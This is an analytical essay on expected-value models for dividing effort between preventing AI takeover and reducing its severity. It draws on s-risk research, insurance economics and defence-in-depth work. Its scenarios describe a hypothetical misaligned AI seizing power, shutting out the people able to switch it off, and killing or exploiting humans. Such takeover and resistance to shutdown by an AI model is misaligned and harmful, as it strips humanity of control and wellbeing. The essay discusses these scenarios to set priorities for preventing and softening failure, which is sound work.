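# Expected-value models for dividing effort between preventing AI failure and making it less severe

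## Two ways to reduce the harm expected from AI failure

An AI failure occurs when advanced AI takes lasting control of the future with goals its makers did not intend. For example, a company might train a system to run its research, and the system might come to pursue computing power for its own ends, shut out the people who could switch it off, and keep control permanently. No AI has done this. Most researchers who think it could happen study how to prevent it. A smaller group also studies how bad it would be if it happened anyway, and whether work done in advance could make it less severe.

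Prevention lowers the probability of AI failure. A test that reveals hidden aims in a model during training counts as prevention, because developers could then correct or discard the model before it had any power. Softening lowers the suffering or other harm that would follow, on average, if failure happened. Training that leaves a model without spite counts as softening, because the model might still seize control but would not aim to hurt anyone. A fail-safe measure, such as a simple backup goal, is a type of softening that takes effect if control fails or if alignment (the match between an AI's goals and its makers' intentions) does.

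### Expected harm and the next unit of effort

Choosing between preventing AI failure and making it less severe requires a common measure. The usual one is expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a river has a one-in-ten chance of flooding a town this year, and a flood would destroy 500 homes. The expected loss is 50 homes. A levee that halves the chance of a flood would reduce the expected loss to 25 homes, and so would stilts that halve the number of homes a flood destroys.

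The same calculation gives the expected disvalue of AI failure as P × S, where P is the probability of failure and S is its average severity. If P is 20% and S is 100 units of harm, the expected disvalue is 20 units. The size of the unit is arbitrary because only comparisons between options matter.

S is an average over many kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how widely their severity varies. If nine failures in ten have a severity of 10 and the tenth has a severity of 910, the average is 100, and 91% of it comes from the rare case.

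The choice also concerns marginal effort, meaning effort added to what others already do. A donor with a million dollars cannot move the whole field from one kind of work to the other. If a hundred teams already build tests for hidden aims and two study backup goals, the donor has to compare a 101st team building tests with a third team studying backup goals. The team studying backup goals might do more good even if tests for hidden aims matter far more overall.

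### How much failures can differ

Making AI failure less severe is worth some effort only if some failures are much worse than others. Three cases show how much their severity can differ.

In the mildest case, an indifferent AI replaces humanity while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people. It covers the planet with factories and power plants. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that expansion on this scale might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for materials, and that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare anyone would let people die as a by-product. If the deaths come quickly and nothing the AI builds afterwards can feel, humanity loses its whole future, but the failure causes little suffering at the time and none later.

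In the second case, the AI takes over and people survive. Redwood Research's author thinks this is quite likely because sparing humans would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use only well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI might spare people if it cared about them very slightly or expected some other power to reward it for doing so. The author guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. These figures depend on other guesses, such as a probability of perhaps 85% that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. One reader found the reasoning sensible but could not put that probability above 10 to 15%.

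Survivors' lives could also differ greatly from one scenario to another. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that an AI with some concern for humans would leave them a small utopia and use the rest of the universe for itself. Redwood Research mentions a shelter on a ruined Earth. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists worse risks, including AI that exploits humans as a resource and inflicts suffering to enforce compliance. How people fare may also depend on how powerful the AI is. According to *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence), a barely superhuman AI would have to fight a long war and might need human labour afterwards, while a vastly superior one would have no use for people. If so, losing to the weaker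 AI could be worse, even though it would be easier to resist.

The third case is a future with vast numbers of suffering digital minds. An AI that spreads through space might run billions of software workers, or simulate the evolution of life in fine detail to learn from it. If those programs could suffer, an AI unconcerned with suffering would have no reason to avoid making them. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that a civilisation from Earth could reach tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one such star lived in misery, 10^16 minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Philosophers dispute whether software can suffer, so this case may be impossible, but if it is possible,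 it would involve far more suffering than the other two.

A Redwood Research author remarks that whether a takeover kills 25% or 90% of people should make little difference to anyone's actions. That is reasonable for someone who thinks mainly about who controls the future, since humanity loses control either way. The remark does not apply to the third case, which differs from the first in much more than how many people now alive die.

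The risk of a future like the third is called an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor defined it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering in Earth's history. That definition was too broad, because it could have included a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had occasional headaches. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, therefore revised it. The current version, which DiGiovanni adopts in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant compared with the suffering otherwise expected in the future. This version still covers the suffering of the digital minds, but it excludes the headaches, and it would exclude the misery of a few billion human captives if people already expected far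 more suffering than that across the future.

S-risks and AI failures only partly overlap. Painless replacement is an AI failure but not an s-risk. A human civilisation that kept full control of its machines could still cause an s-risk by spreading wildlife to other planets without considering how the animals would live, one of DiGiovanni's examples.

### Gloor's case and the maxipok rule

The argument for treating making AI failure less severe as a priority of its own goes back to *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a short report written in June 2016 for the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Gloor credited the central idea to Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. Until then, the institute had focused on whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad from the viewpoint of someone who cares above all about suffering. Gloor came to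 think this question mattered less than it seemed, because AI safety was a large category and people could choose the parts of it that did most against the worst outcomes.

Gloor argued that a very good future requires many things to go right. The right people must build the first AI that gains a decisive advantage over its competitors. They must know how to give it values, and they must have a satisfactory account of what those values are. They may also need to solve problems in the theory of rational decision, and they must guard against many failures that are hard to foresee. If there were four such conditions, each with an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24%. Gloor argued that avoiding the very worst outcomes is less demanding, because it means steering away from some futures rather than reaching a particular one. Few people were working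 on it, so early work might achieve a lot. It would also conflict with hardly any moral view, since people who disagree about what makes a future good mostly agree that vast suffering makes it bad.

This argument does not include an estimate of how much any measure would achieve. A larger target may not make the task easier. If the worst outcomes are a small share of the possible ones, most paths avoid them anyway, and there is less to gain by steering. A fail-safe measure must also work inside an AI that has already escaped its makers' control, which is hard to achieve. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to Gloor's conclusion, calls it unclear whether s-risks are easier to reduce than other long-term risks. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, though the neglect of the subject and the lower bar for success count in its favour.

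Gloor sorted bad AI outcomes into three types. In "controlled AI gone bad", the makers get exactly the AI they wanted, but their aims were cruel or careless. In a near miss, the makers almost succeed in giving the AI human values, but an error leads to a terrible result, such as a universe full of human-like creatures in conditions that the AI wrongly treats as good for them. An uncontrolled AI has goals unrelated to what its makers intended, and any suffering it causes is a side effect. Near misses and uncontrolled AI can both be AI failures in the sense defined above. Controlled AI gone bad is not an AI failure in that sense, because the makers intended the AI's goals, so the suffering it causes belongs to the futures in which AI does not fail.

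The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed a simpler aim, the "maxipok" rule. It says that someone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparably bad loss of humanity's potential). The rule treats humanity's painless replacement and a galaxy of suffering minds as the same failure, so it places no value on making such a catastrophe less severe.

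Whether that is a flaw depends on how value is distributed across possible futures. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a paper by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, traces the rule to an assumption that futures fall into two tight clusters, one near-worthless and one near the best possible. If they did, only the probability of reaching the better cluster would matter. MacAskill and Assadi reject the assumption, partly because different groups may divide the resources of space and use them well or badly, so a future's value could fall anywhere in between. They are mainly interested in improving futures that humanity survives, but they also observe that there is almost certainly no limit to how bad a future can get, though there may be one to how good it can get. Without a limit on how bad things can get, there is no reason to expect AI failures to be about equally bad.

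### Who asks the question now

A few small organisations focus mainly on the worst outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes experiments on how language models pick up malicious personalities in training, and work on ways of bargaining that would keep conflicts between powerful AIs from ending in catastrophe. The charity was seeking $400,000 towards its plans for 2026. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which relies entirely on individual donations, was seeking $200,000 for the same year, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). These are fundraising targets, not whole budgets, but they suggest that the field is still small ten years after Gloor's report.

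Funders face the question more directly, because some of them pay for both kinds of work, and money granted to one is not available for the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the center's donors, and both also support prevention.

People whose main concern is alignment have also considered this question. Forethought's list includes a section on backup plans, which covers what properties humans would prefer in a misaligned AI if one seized power, and how developers could make those properties more likely even if they failed to make the AI safe. The section describes all such plans as significantly worse than building an AI that is aligned and accepts correction. An alignment researcher who agrees could still be unsure whether a tenth or a hundredth of the field's effort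 should go to backup plans.

A model helps these people mainly by showing where they disagree. Two funders may differ over a project to make AI failure less severe because one of them thinks failure is nearly certain, doubts that digital minds can suffer, or expects no benefit from backup goals. Once both have written down their estimates, they can vary one at a time and see whether the recommendation changes. They don't need to argue about an estimate if even a large change to it leaves the recommendation the same.

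The values of P and S have to be estimated outside the model. There is no data on P because nobody has observed an AI takeover, and S depends on unsolved questions about consciousness as well as on moral judgement. DiGiovanni discusses a further problem, which philosophers call cluelessness: the distant effects of an action may depend on so many unknowns that nobody can tell whether it will reduce suffering or add to it. One reply is that certain events, most obviously the arrival of an AI able to lock in its own goals, could fix the conditions of the future for a very long time. People would then need to foresee only how their work affects that event. Even so, DiGiovanni concedes, it may be very hard to tell which lasting conditions are the dangerous ones. A project that would make failures worse will still look worthwhile in the model if its backers enter it as an improvement.

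The simplest form of the model also assumes that softening does not change the probability of failure. For example, it assumes that a laboratory that gives its AI a backup goal does not become more careless, and that the backup goal does not make the AI harder to control. P and S can then vary separately, which makes the effect of each easy to see. In actual projects, the two effects are harder to separate. Forethought's proposal to study how training shapes an AI model's personality might produce models that accept correction, which would be prevention, or it might only produce models without spite. For several of the 2016 proposals, Gloor warned that anyone who pursued them would have to make sure the work did not speed up AI development, especially of the kinds of AI that are hardest to control.

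## The basic model: probability times severity

If prevention changes only the probability of failure, P, and softening changes only its severity, S, a few lines of algebra show how to divide effort between them. The result can also be used to test the common argument that people should turn to softening when failure looks likely.

### The equal-percentage rule

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget B. An amount x goes to prevention and the remainder, y, goes to softening, so x + y = B. Write P(x) for the probability of failure after x units of prevention, and S(y) for its average severity after y units of softening. The expected disvalue is then

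D = P(x) × S(y)

One more unit of prevention lowers P by a small amount, ΔP, and so lowers D by ΔP × S. One more unit of softening lowers S by ΔS, and so lowers D by P × ΔS. Prevention is the better use of the next unit when

ΔP × S > P × ΔS

Dividing both sides by P × S gives

ΔP / P > ΔS / S

The left side is r_P, the proportional rate of prevention, meaning the percentage by which one more unit of effort cuts P. The right side is r_S, the corresponding rate for softening. The next unit should go wherever the rate is higher. If the best division of the budget funds both kinds of work, the two rates must be equal, because otherwise the funder could reduce D by moving a unit from the work with the lower rate to the work with the higher one.

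A 1% cut in P is therefore worth as much as a 1% cut in S, because either leaves 99% of the original D. These are percentages of the current value, so a 1% cut takes a probability of 20% down to 19.8%. A fall of one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, is a 5% cut.

The comparison no longer depends on P or S. If new evidence persuaded the funder that failures would be a thousand times worse than it had thought, each option would do a thousand times as much good as before, and the best division of the budget would stay the same. Higher estimates of P or S are reasons to move money into AI work from other causes, but on their own they don't favour one kind of AI work over the other.

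### The running example

All later calculations start from a 20% probability of failure (P) and an average severity (S) of 1, where one unit of harm is the suffering expected from an average AI failure. One unit of effort, perhaps a year's work by a research team, reduces either P by 1% of its value or S by 3% of its value. The table includes only suffering.

| Use of one unit of effort | P | S | D | Fall in D |
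|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Prevention | 19.8% | 1 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
| Softening | 20% | 0.97 | 0.194 | 0.006 |

A unit of softening reduces expected harm three times as much as a unit of prevention. This result depends entirely on the assumed rates of 1% for prevention and 3% for softening, which nobody has measured. If a unit of softening cut severity by only 1%, the two would be equally effective, and at 0.5% prevention would be twice as effective.

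DiGiovanni and Gloor cite the neglect of softening and its lower bar for success, which are reasons to expect a higher rate for it. Forethought adds that a willingness to accept correction may be an unnatural trait that training rarely produces, while simpler traits, such as a lack of spite, might still be easy to influence. But Gloor expects softening to be hard in projects that take no safety precautions, because someone would first have to persuade the developers to care about it. So 3% and 0.3% are both possible rates.

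If the rates never changed, the funder should spend the whole budget on one kind of work, in this case softening. Ten units of softening would reduce D from 0.200 to 0.147, compared with 0.181 for ten units of prevention and 0.163 for five of each. Dividing the budget is best only when the rates fall as more work is done, as they usually do.

### When failure is likely

People who favour softening failure often start from the difficulty of preventing it. Gloor opens by saying that ordinary AI safety work "looks very difficult", and Forethought presents its backup plans as preparation in case alignment proves very hard and nobody manages to coordinate a halt. Neither argues from the odds alone, but readers could easily generalize their reasoning to the claim that the likelier failure is, the larger the share of effort that should go to softening it.

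Making failure less severe helps only if failure happens, so a unit of this work becomes four times as valuable when the probability of failure rises from 20% to 80%. But a unit of prevention may also become more valuable, depending on what it achieves.

In the running example, a unit of prevention cuts P by 1% of its current value. At 80%, that lowers P to 79.2%, a drop four times as large as the one from 20% to 19.8%. Prevention therefore also becomes four times as valuable, and its value relative to reducing severity doesn't change. If a unit of prevention instead always removed 0.2 percentage points, it would lower P from 80% to 79.8%, and its value would be the same as at 20%.

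| Fall in D from one unit of effort | P = 20% | P = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Softening (S falls by 3%) | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Prevention, fixed percentage (P falls by 1% of itself) | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Prevention, fixed points (P falls by 0.2 points) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Softening's lead, fixed percentage | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Softening's lead, fixed points | 3 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

The argument holds only on the second assumption about prevention. Which assumption is more accurate depends on why P is high. Suppose a new test would avert one AI failure in a hundred, wherever the failure began. If failure is four times as likely, the test removes four times as much risk, so the fixed percentage is the right assumption. Now suppose the work makes only one laboratory's systems safer, and removes a tenth of the 2 percentage points that laboratory contributes to the total risk. The work removes 0.2 points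 even if reckless competitors have raised P to 80%, so a fixed number of points is the right assumption.

Many cases probably lie in between. In the earlier illustration of Gloor's argument, four conditions each have a 70% chance of being met. If all four are necessary for avoiding AI failure, the probability of failure is 76%. Work that reduces the chance of missing one condition by a tenth, from 30% to 27%, lowers the probability of failure to 75%, a proportional cut of about 1.4%. If each condition had a 95% chance instead, the probability of failure would be 18.5%, and reducing the chance of missing one condition by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, would produce a proportional cut of about 2.3%. Prevention produces a smaller proportional cut in the riskier world because fixing one fault achieves little when the others are likely to cause failure anyway. Softening's lead would be about 1.7 times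 as large in that world, well short of four times.

The fixed-points assumption can also work against softening. If a unit of prevention always removes 0.2 percentage points from P, prevention is the better choice when P is below about 6.7%. At a P of 2%, it would reduce expected harm more than three times as much as softening would. Someone who uses the assumption to argue for softening when failure looks likely should also accept that it favors prevention when failure looks unlikely.

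### Self-protection and self-insurance

The distinction between lowering a probability and lowering a severity comes from the economics of insurance. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced it in 1972, according to Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey *Prevention and precaution*. They used "self-protection" for measures that make a loss less likely, such as stronger locks or window bars, and "self-insurance" for measures that make a loss smaller, such as fire sprinklers. Economists often use "prevention" for both, so readers need to check which meaning an author intends.

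Courbage and colleagues describe a household that has a certain wealth, w, and some chance of losing part of it. Spending on self-protection lowers the probability of the loss, p, and spending on self-insurance lowers its size, L. The survey treats the two decisions separately. For a household that cares only about its average wealth, they combine into a single quantity to maximise:

w − x − y − p(x) × L(y)

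Here x and y are the amounts the household spends on each measure. The last term has the same form as P × S, and the equal-percentage rule applies to it. A household with a 2% annual chance of a $10,000 burglary expects to lose $200 a year. It should pay up to $20 a year for locks that cut the chance by a tenth, and the same for a safe that cuts the loss by a tenth. A household that especially fears large losses would value the locks and the safe differently.

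The household can also keep its money, which is why x and y appear as costs. In the AI model, the funder has already committed the budget and only has to decide how to divide it.

Ehrlich and Becker also found that self-insurance and bought insurance are substitutes, so when insurance becomes more expensive, people buy less of it and do more to limit their own losses. But insurance can increase self-protection, with insured people doing more to avoid a loss than they would without it. This part of the theory has no counterpart for AI failure, because no insurer could compensate humanity after a lasting takeover, which leaves softening as the nearest thing to insurance.

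Some measures reduce both probability and severity. Good brakes, for example, make a car accident less likely and less severe if it happens. The research on model personalities that Forethought proposes might do the same for AI failure. When a project's percentage cuts to P and S are small, their sum is approximately the percentage cut to D. If a unit of this research cut P by 0.5% and S by 1.5%, D would fall by about 2%, from 0.200 to 0.196. That is twice the benefit of a unit of prevention in the running example and two-thirds of the benefit of a unit of softening.

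Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, extended the distinction from individuals to countries protecting their security. For example, a government can negotiate to make a war less likely, or build shelters so that fewer people die if one happens.

### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. They divide the path to extinction into three stages: a catastrophe starts, grows to a global scale, and then kills everyone or leaves survivors who never recover. They call the layers of defence at these stages prevention, response and resilience. If terrorists planned to release an engineered virus, stopping them would be prevention and containing the outbreak would be response. Resilience would include isolated communities that the virus never reached.

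The probability of extinction from a given threat is the product of three factors:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 20%, p is 1%. Halving any of the three factors reduces p to 0.5%. Cutting a factor by five percentage points reduces p to 0.5% for c, 0.75% for e and 0.9% for g. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to ask which factor they can halve the most times, rather than which one they can lower by the most percentage points.

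They add that a factor close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be a global one, so the response stage offers little to gain. They would spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies for the survivors. The same point supports a weaker version of the argument from likely failure. Someone who puts P at 95% has some reason to expect a low r_P, though how low depends on the obstacles to prevention, as in the example with four conditions.

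The paper's advice on dividing money among the layers depends on the size of the budget. A large budget should give substantial amounts to all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out and another layer then becomes equally good value. A small budget may run out before that happens, in which case a single layer might deserve all of it. The advice to spread effort therefore fits a government or a whole research field better than a single donor. The paper does not cover how to divide money between threats. It also does not cover how the layers affect one another, beyond giving the example that traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment.

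One of the paper's examples is an AI that learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its goals. Such an AI could anticipate the survivors' plans and respond to them, which makes resilience weaker against an AI than against an asteroid. If this makes e close to 100% and hard to reduce, the halving rule favours the earlier layers.

Response and resilience are not forms of softening, which concerns what happens after every layer has failed. All three layers lower the probability of a single outcome, extinction, and the formula treats a painless extinction the same as an agonising one. If people shut down an AI halfway through a takeover, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call that response. In the P × S model it is prevention, because the AI never gains lasting control.

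Unlike a probability, severity has no upper limit, and people can reduce it in very different ways. In the earlier example with an average of 100, one failure in ten had a severity of 910 and the rest had 10. Turning half of the severe failures into ordinary ones would reduce the average to 55, while halving the severity of the ordinary failures would reduce it only to 95.5. When one rare type of failure accounts for most of the harm, the chance of that type behaves much like a fourth factor in the formula. Work on severity has no such factor to reduce if the harm is spread evenly across failures.

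### Percentages of harm and percentages of value

The equal-percentage rule holds only for quantities that are multiplied together. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) estimates the value of the future as Surviving × Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The *Supplement*'s illustrative values are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing.

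With those numbers, adding one percentage point to Flourishing does eight times as much good as adding one to Surviving. Forethought prefers to compare shortfalls, meaning the distance of each factor from 100%. Closing 1% of the shortfall in Flourishing does 36 times as much good as closing 1% of the shortfall in Surviving. But raising either factor by 1% of its current value does the same amount of good, which follows from the equal-percentage rule. To compare two kinds of work that each achieve "a 1% improvement", readers therefore need to know what the percentage is of. In the running example, a unit of prevention cuts the chance of failure by 1% of its current value, but it raises the chance of avoiding failure by only 0.25% of its current value, from 80% to 80.2%.

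The two models also leave out different benefits. Forethought's model assigns a value near zero to the future after an existential catastrophe, so making that future somewhat less bad counts for almost nothing. The P × S model excludes any value or suffering in futures without AI failure, so it doesn't count the benefit of saving a good future through prevention.

The *Supplement* raises a further difficulty for both models. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a 38% risk. The overall risk is 20%, the same as P in the running example. But if a catastrophe happens, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. Forethought uses this to argue that preventing catastrophes may be worth less than it seems, because the worlds where one would otherwise happen tend to have poor prospects in other ways.

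The softening rate r_S therefore has to describe the worlds in which failures happen. Suppose that failures are equally severe in both worlds, and that a unit of softening cuts severity by 6% in the well-run world, where developers adopt it, and by nothing in the badly run one. A simple average gives the 3% of the running example. But only 5% of failures happen in the well-run world, so the true rate is 0.3%, and prevention that cut the risk by 1% in both worlds would be more than three times as good as softening. This reversal depends on prevention reaching the badly run world. If only careful developers adopted prevention too, and it cut their 2% risk by a relative 2%, its overall rate would be 0.1%, and softening would again be three times as good.

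## Diminishing returns and neglectedness

The running example has so far used fixed rates, but few kinds of work behave like that. Researchers usually start with the most promising projects, so the hundredth team achieves less than the tenth. How fast the rates fall determines when a funder should divide the budget and how much weight Gloor's point about neglect deserves.

### When to divide the budget

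Suppose P depends on X, the total effort that everyone has put into prevention so far, and S depends on Y, the total effort put into softening:

P ∝ X^−a and S ∝ Y^−b

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents a and b show how strongly harm responds to effort. If a is 1, doubling the total effort on prevention halves P. If b is 0.3, doubling the total effort on softening cuts S by about 19%. For small changes, the proportional rates are

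r_P = a / X and r_S = b / Y

Both rates fall as the totals grow. The best totals make the two rates equal, which happens when X / Y = a / b.

If past spending totals 100 units on prevention and 10 on softening, with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the rates are 1/100, or 1%, for prevention and 0.3/10, or 3%, for softening, as in the running example. The next 20 units should go to softening, which raises its total to 30 and lowers its rate to 1%, equal to prevention's. After that, a funder should give 10 units to prevention for every 3 to softening.

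| New units to spend | D if all go to prevention | D if all go to softening | Best division | D with best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.177 | All to softening | 0.177 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.144 | All to softening | 0.144 |
| 150 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 100 to prevention, 50 to softening | 0.058 |

A donor with 5 or 20 units should still support only one kind of work. A funder with 150 units should divide them and give prevention more, even though softening starts with a threefold lead. Past effort determines where the next unit should go, and the exponents determine the eventual shares. Softening's lead would last for 50 more units if b were 0.6, and softening would have no lead if b were 0.1.

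### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who compare very different problems often ask about scale (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already receives). Owen Cotton-Barratt, the lead author of the paper on defence in depth, gave these ideas a formal version. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Prospecting for gold*, a talk on finding the best ways to do good, multiplied three quantities:

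good done per extra unit = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra unit)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate percentages and leaves the good done by one more unit of effort. In the running example, a 1% cut in either P or S lowers D by 0.002, so the scale is the same for both kinds of work. The exponents a and b are the tractability terms.

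| | Scale | Tractability | Neglectedness | Fall in D per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.002 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Softening | 0.002 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.006 |

In this example, making AI failure less severe is less than a third as tractable as preventing it. It comes out ahead only because one unit of effort increases its resources by 10%, compared with 1% for prevention. The scale of the two problems will differ once the model includes the value of a good future.

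An extra unit of effort does more in a neglected area only if returns diminish. Donny Feng's explanation of the framework shows this with a curve of impact against effort that flattens as effort grows. Some work has increasing returns instead. For example, if researchers have designed a backup goal but no company has installed it, their work has not yet reduced severity, and the team that persuades a company to use it would produce the entire reduction. A crowded field that is close to such a step can be a better choice than a neglected one. A funder who can directly estimate what the next unit of effort would achieve does not need the three-part formula.

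### The case for logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt also argued for a particular shape of curve in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The argument concerns one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows how much effort is needed even to within a factor of ten. In a simplified model, effort achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. Because nobody knows where the threshold is, each extra unit of effort brings some chance of reaching it.

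Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 10,000 units of effort, and the threshold is equally likely to be between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. If it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a solution by the time total effort reaches z is

log(z / 10) / log(10,000 / 10)

The chance of solving the problem is one-third at 100 units and two-thirds at 1,000. Each doubling of effort adds about 10 percentage points, whether from 10 to 20 or from 5,000 to 10,000. These logarithmic returns strongly favour early work. After 10 units without success, the next unit has a 1.4% chance of solving the problem, compared with 0.2% after 100 units without success.

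Another version of the model sets no upper limit on difficulty and uses a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases. After z units without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α / z, where α is a constant. This has the same form as a / X and b / Y, so the curves in the running example describe the case where prevention and softening are each a single problem of this kind and solving either one removes all the harm. The theory does not give a value for α, but Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have already solved.

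The Global Priorities Project post lists cases where the approximation fails. If a task includes 1,000 units of slow, predictable work, the first few hundred units will not finish it. Softening could include such a stage if researchers had to understand which software can suffer before they could design anything useful.

A problem may also be impossible to solve. In the discussion below the post, Cotton-Barratt recommends multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. If there is a 50% chance that nothing can make AI failure less severe, softening's rate in the running example falls from 3% to 1.5%. The lower rate alone would end softening's lead after 5 more units, but the lead would end after about 4 because each unit without success makes it more likely that the problem is impossible.

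Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement with the estimates for Surviving and Flourishing, uses logarithmic returns to argue that tractability varies less than people might expect. Suppose each doubling of effort solves 10% of an ordinary problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. One doubling would almost solve a problem ten times more tractable, and few large, neglected problems are that easy. Forethought concludes that problems which seem at all tractable often differ in tractability by no more than a hundredfold. The exceptions are problems that are impossible to solve in theory or that nobody knows how to attack. Neglect can vary by far more than a hundredfold, so it may matter more than tractability when comparing problems.

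### How many people and how much money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a donation platform, lists how much the main funders of AI safety give. The entries total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another. The largest entry for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, also covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

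About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The field is probably larger, since these figures miss many academics who work on safety elsewhere.

The organisations that focus on s-risks are tiny by comparison. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to spend £1.5 million in its *2025 Budget*, about half of the £2.97 million in its *CLR Budget 2024*. Both budgets exclude the charity's grantmaking fund. The charity's income fell from £3.38 million in 2022 to £2.31 million in 2024, while its spending rose from £1.72 million to £2.36 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*.

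The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) put its usual annual budget at about $125,000 and expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. Its seven staff members were equivalent to about five full-time employees, and one co-founder needed no regular salary. The Center on Long-Term Risk had about five full-time researchers in 2025, so the two charities together had the equivalent of perhaps ten full-time staff.

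The two charities' combined budget for 2025 was about $2.1 million. Grants for AI safety as a whole were about 270 times as large, far more than the tenfold gap in the running example. But these figures do not measure prevention and softening exactly. The Center for Reducing Suffering works on moral questions as well as AI, and much AI safety money goes to problems other than takeover, such as misuse. Other organizations also work on softening. The Swiss funder Macroscopic, for instance, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 across several areas, including cooperation between advanced AI systems. If others do nine times as much softening as the two charities, the gap is about 27 to 1.

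Even a gap of 27 to 1 has a large effect in the formula. If total past effort stands in the same ratio and a is 1, softening is the better choice whenever b is above 0.037, the value at which doubling all softening work would cut severity by just 2.5%. At 270 to 1, a cut of about 0.25% would be enough. The formula becomes unreliable when past effort is very small, because the predicted benefit of the next unit grows without limit as past effort approaches zero. In practice, the first researchers in a field may spend years finding out what to study.

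### What neglect is evidence of

A field may be small because few people care about its problem, in which case early work may still bring easy gains. It may also be small because capable people looked at the problem and found no way to make progress. The formula counts neglect only as an advantage, but in the second case neglect is also evidence that b is low.

Suppose a funder initially thinks softening is equally likely to be workable (b = 0.6) or hopeless (b = 0), which gives the average of 0.3 used in the running example. The funder also thinks a workable field would have had a 20% chance of remaining tiny for ten years, and a hopeless one an 80% chance. Learning that the field is still tiny should lower the funder's probability that it is workable from 50% to 20%. Softening's rate then falls from 3% to 1.2%, barely above prevention's 1%. But if hardly anyone cares about the problem,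 even a workable field might have had a 60% chance of remaining tiny. If the hopeless field's chance is still 80%, softening's rate falls only to about 2.6%.

Much of the evidence suggests indifference or a lack of suitable people. Forethought says that even latent interest in making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better is tiny. The Center on Long-Term Risk says a funding shortfall reduced its 2023 budget, and it lost its executive director and then its research director in 2025. Many of the first people to study s-risks took up the subject because of their moral views, and few had experience training AI systems. People with that experience may not have tried working on s-risks.

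Other evidence suggests the work is hard. Nine years after Gloor's report, the Center on Long-Term Risk was still developing ways to judge whether its projects would reduce s-risks or could make them worse. It warned that many intuitive approaches could have unintended consequences. Funders may also have held back because they doubted the work would succeed, so the field could lack good ideas as well as money.

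The history of AI safety gives some reason to hope that softening will become easier to make progress on. According to Forethought's supplement, progress on AI takeover looked very hard a decade ago, and its authors were very sceptical. Research then clarified what to do, machine learning advanced enough to allow experiments, and new organisations gave people somewhere to work. But AI safety was chosen as an example after it had grown, and people rarely write about fields that stayed small because their research produced little.

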